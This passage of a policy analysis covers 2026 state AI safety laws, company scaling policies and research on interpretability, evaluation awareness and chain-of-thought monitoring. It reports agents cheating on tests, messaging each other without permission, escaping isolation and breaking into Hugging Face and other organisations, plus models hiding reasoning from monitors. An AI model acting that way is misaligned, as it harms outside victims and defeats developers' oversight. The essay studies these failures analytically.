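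SB 53 mainly makes a voluntary promise enforceable. The largest developers already published safety frameworks but could ignore them without breaking any law aimed at AI. Now a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, can face a fine. The framework must also address risks from models used only inside the company, including models that get around the company's oversight. SB 53 is clearer on this point than the AI Act.

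Audits also check whether the company is telling the truth. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes SB 315 as shifting from having companies document how they manage risk to having them show that the process works. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid based on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

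The compute threshold is the one technical number in these laws that will become outdated. But California's definition counts compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so it captures some of the work behind reasoning models. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definition, but only the legislature can change it. New York gave its financial services department broad power to write rules, which could make its law easier to update.

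A disclosure law does not ensure that a developer's framework is strict. The developer chooses its own thresholds and may loosen them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Under the Illinois act, an auditor checks whether the company met the act's requirements and whether its internal controls work, but not whether its limits are strict enough, so a company with low standards could pass. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 lets officials block a release because they think a model is too dangerous.

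Disclosure and audits also can't make up for poor tests, since confirming that the company ran a test doesn't make the test any better.

### Objections to the state laws

The state laws are so far too similar for differences between them to be a serious problem. Trump warned in his order of "50 discordant" state standards, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging patchwork. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect set a national standard. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor can satisfy most of the requirements in all three states. California and Illinois can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own.

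The federalism complaint is harder to answer. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Illinois legislators can therefore set a rule for companies nationwide, even though most Americans cannot vote them out. Congress could fix this by passing a federal standard, but banning state laws without passing one would leave no rule in place.

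The burden on developers looks modest. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write a safety framework, and the largest developers already had one. The auditor laws affect more firms, and the Business Software Alliance, the software industry's lobby group, opposed California's auditor bill in its letter *Assembly Bill 1405* (2025). California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version of the auditor register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

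Critics of the penalties have a stronger case. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million and 0.01% for one that makes $10 billion, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. SB 53's fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. The best reply is that fines can add up across violations, and that a public lawsuit over false safety claims could drive away customers and investors and do far more damage than the fines. Whistleblowers also make violations harder to hide, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that they can sue over retaliation in California. But a company that expects to gain billions from an early release might still accept both the fine and the publicity.

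Industry also influenced the bills. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them, giving up provisions on safety and liability. Supporters can reply that the academics' report recommended transparency and that advocacy groups, not companies, sponsored the bill. Both accounts fit the evidence. Disclosure was a reasonable place to start, but most leading developers had already accepted the law's central duty, and the law omits the parts of SB 1047 they disliked most.

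### SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener called the omission a mistake.

The gap comes from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means a risk of more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent can therefore escape a test and break into another company's systems without triggering the duty to report. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering such a case, because its definition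 included a model that acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* adds that OpenAI wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security controls. These changes would address the kind of incident that had just embarrassed the company. The statement Engadget quotes does not ask for larger fines or for a regulator with the power to stop a test.

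California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by December 2026. Companies may have complied, or the state may have had trouble finding violations. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies have filed. From January 2027, the emergency services office must publish anonymised information each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The published information will leave out any model escape that injured nobody and that the developer chose not to report.

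## Company safety commitments (2023 to 2026)

The safety frameworks that California now requires large developers to publish and follow began as voluntary promises. Their main attraction was speed, because a company can adopt a policy without waiting for a legislature and revise it as soon as testing methods improve. Anthropic (2026) lists nine versions of its own policy, issued in under three years.

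On 21 July 2023 the White House announced pledges from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The pledges were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

| Commitment | Date | Full months since GPT-4's release | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges | 21 July 2023 | 4 | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights, report capabilities and limits |
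| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 6 | Match safeguards to capabilities, and pause if the safeguards fall behind |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 9 | Rate each model's risks, and stop release or development above set levels |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 14 | Publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and don't build or release a model that can't be kept below them |

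The White House pledges did not say what a company must do if its tests found something alarming. The later commitments did.

### How an if-then commitment works

When Anthropic (2026) looked back on its first policy, it described the problem as one of handling risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. Its solution was a conditional promise, which works like this for biological weapons:

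1. The developer names a dangerous capability. Here, it is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon.
2. It tests its models for that capability.
3. If a model reaches the level, stricter safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 includes classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the weights.
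4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer pauses until they are.

People who disagree about when a danger will emerge can all accept a promise like this, because if the capability never appears, the developer's only expense is the tests.

Testing is the hard part of these commitments. A model can improve between rounds, so the developer needs a margin of safety. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in scaling. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and it extended the interval to six months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. The longer interval therefore needed a wider margin, even though Anthropic could not confidently predict one.

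### What reviews of compliance found

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House pledges, using what the companies had made public. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was just above half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they didn't disclose, but outsiders had no way to tell.

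The companies that signed in Seoul were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. By that March, the number of signatories had grown to 20, and METR counted 12 that had published frameworks.

Anthropic also reviewed itself and reported in its policy's change log that it had finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason before it answers, so they could have understated the model's abilities. The company judged the added risk minimal. These are small lapses, and few other companies have published anything similar. But Anthropic responded to the missed deadline partly by doubling the time it allows itself.

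It is harder to check whether a company has kept a vague promise than whether it has missed a deadline. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's standard for safeguards doesn't make clear how much assurance would be enough.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic described this a little more softly in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran the safety procedures. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post doubted that Anthropic would wait until its safeguards were sufficient.

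The policy had some effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that its new model had reached the threshold for biological weapons capability. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better classifiers.

About a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing the model weights. In 2023, the company had also said it would write its ASL-4 measures before reaching ASL-3. It added some thresholds and safeguard requirements for more capable models in March 2025, but in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

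On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter protections are mostly recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

News reports said that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. That is nearly right, but a duty to delay survives in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress:

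- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their level of safety, and delay until it does.

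In the most likely situation, which falls between these two, several companies have similar models and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no duty to delay. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but so can a company with no policy.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are out by the time such studies finish. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act, and the third was that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. The research organisation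 RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy and openly rewrote the promise instead, which was more honest.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2 required the company to reduce risk to acceptable levels in the meantime if it could not apply ASL-3 safeguards immediately. Anthropic had not declared that any model had passed a level for which it lacked the required safeguards. But two weeks before the rewrite, it had reported that its threshold for automating AI research was becoming hard to rule out, so it changed the commitment when it might soon have had to act on it.

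Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other companies create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must now both approve. An outside review is required only when a report covers a model above the threshold just described and its public version omits significant parts.

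California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law. Anthropic meets the state's requirements through a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy, so the state may not be able to enforce the policy that gets the public's attention.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of danger in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity levels are as follows.

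| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Protect the weights; guard against misuse before release; guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

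This version, from April 2025, was looser than the original in some respects. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules would deal with it. The company also said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had added a similar footnote to its policy in October 2024, stating that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level without equivalent ones.

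OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and applied safeguards to the released product, as the framework required. The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards for models used inside the company. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the agents were in a test environment without them. The framework requires protection against misbehaving High models before "large-scale internal deployment". Hundreds of agents took part, which is large-scale, but OpenAI could argue that a test isn't a deployment.

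The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on SB 53, so a voluntary promise can have legal consequences even without a law on AI. No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

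On 7 August, a few weeks after the break-in, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a single file.

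OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

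The framework allowed this release if the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and OpenAI concluded that they did. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, so OpenAI judged its own compliance.

OpenAI's conduct during development is harder to reconcile with the text of its framework. After the August warning, it paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls but continued other work. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it published its account of the safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt applies only once a model is known to be Critical, and that it had the new controls in place by then. That reading of the clause is defensible but generous, because the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models merely forecast to reach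 that level.

In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but it did not do so in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way, and OpenAI released Astra under the 2025 levels. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a structured safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

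### Did evidence or competition change the policies?

Both companies had always called their policies living documents, and some of the changes do seem to reflect what they had learned. A fixed list of tests becomes obsolete quickly, so it made sense for Anthropic to require a reasoned argument about risk instead. OpenAI's new safeguards went further than they would have if the company cared only about staying ahead. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, and it accepted delays to its research.

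However, OpenAI made its biggest changes after an accident. It paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, before it had any evidence that Astra might be Critical. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was cutting frontier training off from the live internet and requiring a safety review at every stage. These are real improvements, but they provide little evidence about whether an if-then commitment can stop a company before something goes wrong.

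The case that competition loosened the policies rests on timing. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it had to meet that standard. As its models approached the higher levels, it gave up the general duty to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that in 2023.

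The evidence better supports the second reading for Anthropic, because the company itself gives competition as a reason. Ambiguous tests explain why it stopped relying on fixed levels, but not why a pause should depend on what competitors do. If anything, they are a reason for more caution. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but it was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic already had several competitors. The new facts were that governments had not stepped in and that Anthropic was closer to having to give something up to keep its promise.

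OpenAI's record is more mixed. It tightened its practices considerably in 2026, but its written rules did not keep up with them. There is no sign that it relied on the clause about competitors to justify releasing Astra.

Internal records would help most in deciding between the two readings. Dated drafts and test results would show whether Anthropic began rewriting its policy when its tests proved inconclusive or when a launch was at risk, and whether OpenAI settled on its Critical safeguards before or after it chose a release date. California's suit could make some of OpenAI's records public.

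The companies' future conduct would also be informative. If binding rules held every competitor to the same safeguards, Anthropic would lose its stated reason for tying its pledge to competitors and should be willing to restore the general duty to pause. If either company tightened a policy at real commercial cost without an accident prompting it, that would be informative too.

Outside experts could check whether the new safeguards protect as well as the promises they replaced. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations deep access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, one of the four, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI chose the assessors, so the value of their checks will depend largely on whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes.

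## Whether understanding and control have kept up (2023 to 2026)

A company's safety policy works only if the company can tell what its model can do and can stop it from doing what it shouldn't. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argued that research on both was falling behind. The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, had 25 authors, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

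### The argument that safety research lags

Their reasoning, in outline:

1. Companies are racing to build systems that pursue goals and act in the world on their own, and they have the money to keep scaling them up.
2. Even a well-meaning developer can end up with a model that pursues the wrong goal. Training rewards rarely capture everything the developer wants, and training data never cover every situation the model will meet.
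3. A more capable model is better at exploiting weaknesses in tests and supervision, for example by producing answers that are false but convincing.
4. Computing power buys capability, but it doesn't by itself solve the safety problems. Those need dedicated research, which made up only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications.
5. Competition pushes firms and governments to cut back on expensive human checks.
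6. Unless developers and governments change course, people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems.

The argument depends most on the claims about supervision and computing power. If a model gets harder to supervise as it improves, safety research has to advance just to keep the risk where it is. If money buys capability more easily than safety, a race between companies widens the gap between the two by default. Someone who expects AI to do much of the safety research could reject the claim about computing power, because extra computing power would then improve safety too.

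Bengio and colleagues asked major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but they don't claim to know how hard the problems in these areas are.

Understanding and control involve at least three abilities: explaining why a model did something, predicting before release what it will do, and keeping it within its assigned task. A developer can have one without the others. For example, it might be able to keep a model within its task but not explain why the model did something.

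### Explaining a model's behaviour

A developer can read every weight in a model, but the numbers are unlabeled. Interpretability research tries to work out what they do. An early obstacle was that a single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so examining units one at a time explains little.

In October 2023 researchers at Anthropic made progress on this with a very small language model with one transformer layer. They trained a second network to rebuild the activity of the model's 512 units from a much larger set of components, with a penalty for using many of them at once. This produced more than 4,000 "features", many of which stood for something recognisable, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

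By May 2024, Anthropic researchers had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer. This showed that the feature was a cause of the behaviour, not just a by-product.

In March 2025 Anthropic traced how features combine and found, for example, that Claude 3.5 Haiku can pick a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. The method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even those accounts covered only part of the computation.

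A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and capability in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but he thought enormously powerful models might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He cited an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and four others looked for it. Three found it, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that they needed interpretability.

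Interpretability seems to have played little part in explaining the most serious incidents of 2026, in which models from both leading American laboratories broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) use logs and the models' written reasoning to reconstruct what the models were trying to do. Neither post mentions examining the models' internals.

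OpenAI found that some of the bad habits became more common during training, and that training had rewarded them. But it said only that this "may have contributed" to the later behaviour.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, headed one part of his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) "Intellect we don't fully understand".

The methods may soon get a more practical test. In November OpenAI agreed to let interpretability researchers from the company Goodfire analyse its models' internals, partly to monitor training runs, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

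### Predicting behaviour before release

Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a test can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability, and warned that a model might behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

In May 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from ordinary use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

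That September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses had raised the possibility of a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal features linked to detecting tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its good behaviour in tests therefore depended partly on detecting them, which makes a clean result less reassuring. The experiment was also a practical success for interpretability, because researchers had to find the features before they could suppress them.

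The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulation, did real damage in 2026. In the incidents Anthropic describes, the models were falsely told in a prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 correctly noted in its reasoning that, on the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

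A more lifelike test is harder for a model to recognise, so its results are a better guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use. But a model that has met many lifelike simulations may also have more reason to treat a real hospital or bank as another simulation, so testers may find it hard to reduce both problems at once.

Models can also misjudge how a test works. During the Hugging Face break-in, many of OpenAI's agents had already cheated to get the answers they needed. They continued the attack because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI was using a different version without this check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. A developer who looked only at the scores would not have learned that the agents had cheated or why they continued the attack.

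### Reading a model's reasoning

Since reasoning models appeared, developers have also been able to read the chain of thought a model writes as it works. A second model, called a monitor, can check this text and alert staff if it shows an intention to cheat or break into a system.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, called monitoring models' written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, though some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. On hard problems, a model needs its written reasoning as working memory, so hiding it would make the model worse at the task. Developers could lose this way of monitoring models if they trained them to write reasoning that looks good, or built models that do more of their thinking without words.

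Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a way to measure how much a monitor can learn. They use three kinds of test:

- Change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer.
- See whether the monitor can tell which of several methods the model used.
- See whether the monitor can tell that the result has a certain property, such as code that cheats.

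The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, it reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as The Stack, a technology news site, noted. OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its own chain of thought, since more control could let it disguise its reasoning from a monitor. That score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to Forkast.

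Astra's design may also make its reasoning harder to follow. It uses a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before producing each word, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

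OpenAI gives some reasons to be less worried. The evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to. The risk seems mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI has also released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the September figures may no longer describe its best model. But according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, Pachocki argues that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable.

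This decline matters especially because OpenAI made monitoring a main part of its response to the Hugging Face break-in. It now requires a monitor on all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. If the models' reasoning becomes less informative, OpenAI will have to rely more on an agent's actions than on its plans, and will often detect problems later.

### The break-ins of 2026

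The table compares the two companies' own accounts of the break-ins.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model |
| Setting | Cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards | Cybersecurity tests without the safeguards used after release |
| Main causes | Agents trying to cheat on very hard tasks; isolation that failed | A misconfigured test with open internet access |
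| Outside victims | Hugging Face, and an application on the cloud service Modal | Three organisations |
| Scale | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server workers and copied four private code repositories | Six runs out of 141,006 reviewed; the worst reached several hundred rows of a company's data |
| First break-in to discovery by the developer | 8 days (Hugging Face) | About 3 months for the earliest |
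| Discovery to public disclosure | 2 days | 6 days |

The eight days for Hugging Face understate how long OpenAI had to act. OpenAI's technical report gives the earlier history. On 12 May an agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began using the service as a message board. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

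On 27 June a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that it didn't have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

People at OpenAI therefore first noticed the behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The leaders responsible for responding in July did not know how significant the messages were. The failure was at least as much organisational as technical, and a better monitor would not have helped if its alerts had gone to people who didn't recognise the danger.

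Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. It published a notice on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

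OpenAI identifies four habits behind the agents' behaviour: cheating for a higher score, refusing to give up on seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. The agents did not begin with a plan to attack anyone. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had no safe way to stop, and OpenAI now trains its models to report that a task is broken instead of looking for increasingly risky ways to finish it.

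Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task. When a different agent posted "GO" on the board, the hesitant one took it as permission and carried on. Testing one model at a time would not have revealed this weakness, since it appeared only when agents could influence one another.

Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It began reviewing its records on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

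Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models misunderstood their situation, and the test required them to attack something. This explains much of what happened, but not the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7. In all four runs that affected one company, that model eventually recognised that the systems were real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

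The misconfiguration excuse is even weaker for OpenAI, whose agents found and used previously unknown flaws to get out. The news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### Evidence that control is improving

The same incidents provide some of the best evidence that developers can control their models. OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions around the model, and found that they could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors used in its investigation with what it learned from the incident.

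OpenAI therefore had much of what it needed to prevent the break-in, but had not applied it to its tests. Knowledge of how to control agents had not fallen as far behind as the outcome suggests, but it can prevent an accident only if companies apply it beforehand.

OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape containment so that it can find weaknesses first. It says it relies on these barriers because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Better containment can make up for poor understanding while a model is in a laboratory, but it is much less useful after release because customers want agents that can use the internet.

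Newer models also seem to behave better. The most recent of Anthropic's three models stopped by itself once it identified its target as real, but it had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. According to OpenAI, Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. This result is less convincing because Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, so researchers cannot check as easily whether it behaves well in general or only when it detects a test.

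Some formal assessments have been reassuring. In October 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage as very low but not negligible, and METR broadly agreed after reviewing the case. The rating concerns only catastrophic harm, so it is compatible with the break-ins, which were serious but far from catastrophic.

Companies are also putting more work into safety. OpenAI recorded 77% more workweeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January. But outsiders don't know how much its other research grew over the same months, so they can't tell whether safety's share rose or how close OpenAI is to the one-third that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

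### Can AI do the safety research?

The most hopeful reply to Bengio and colleagues is that capable models can do alignment research themselves. OpenAI makes this argument for the automated researcher it is trying to build. If OpenAI is right, each advance in capability also speeds up safety work.

Some of this is already happening. In July 2025 Anthropic gave an AI agent the same task its human teams had faced, which was to find the flaw hidden in a model. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Anthropic's 2026 review of test records probably depended on automation too. The company found all three incidents within two days, while a person reading the 141,006 runs at one minute each would take more than 2,300 hours.

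These searches have definite targets, so success is fairly easy to check. Much alignment research begins with deciding what to look for, and models did badly at that in METR's November tests. Flawed safety research could also look convincing, and the people checking it might miss the flaw for the same reason they needed an AI to do the work. Automation should therefore help first with monitoring and searching for known kinds of failure, and only later with judging whether a model is trustworthy. Until then, it narrows the gap in control more than the gap in understanding.

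### Where the gap has widened

The clearest evidence that developers are falling behind is in predicting how models will behave. Models can often recognise tests, agents do things in groups that they don't do alone, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its weaker predecessor. The OpenAI comparison is especially useful because it applied the same kind of test to successive models. Wrong predictions also have worse consequences now that models can act for hours rather than only give advice.

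Developers' ability to keep models within their task fell further behind the models' capabilities until at least July 2026, and it is hard to say what has happened since. Agents became able to break into well-run companies before their developers had put proper barriers around the tests. OpenAI's monitoring and isolation are now much stronger, and its newer models break fewer rules in tests.

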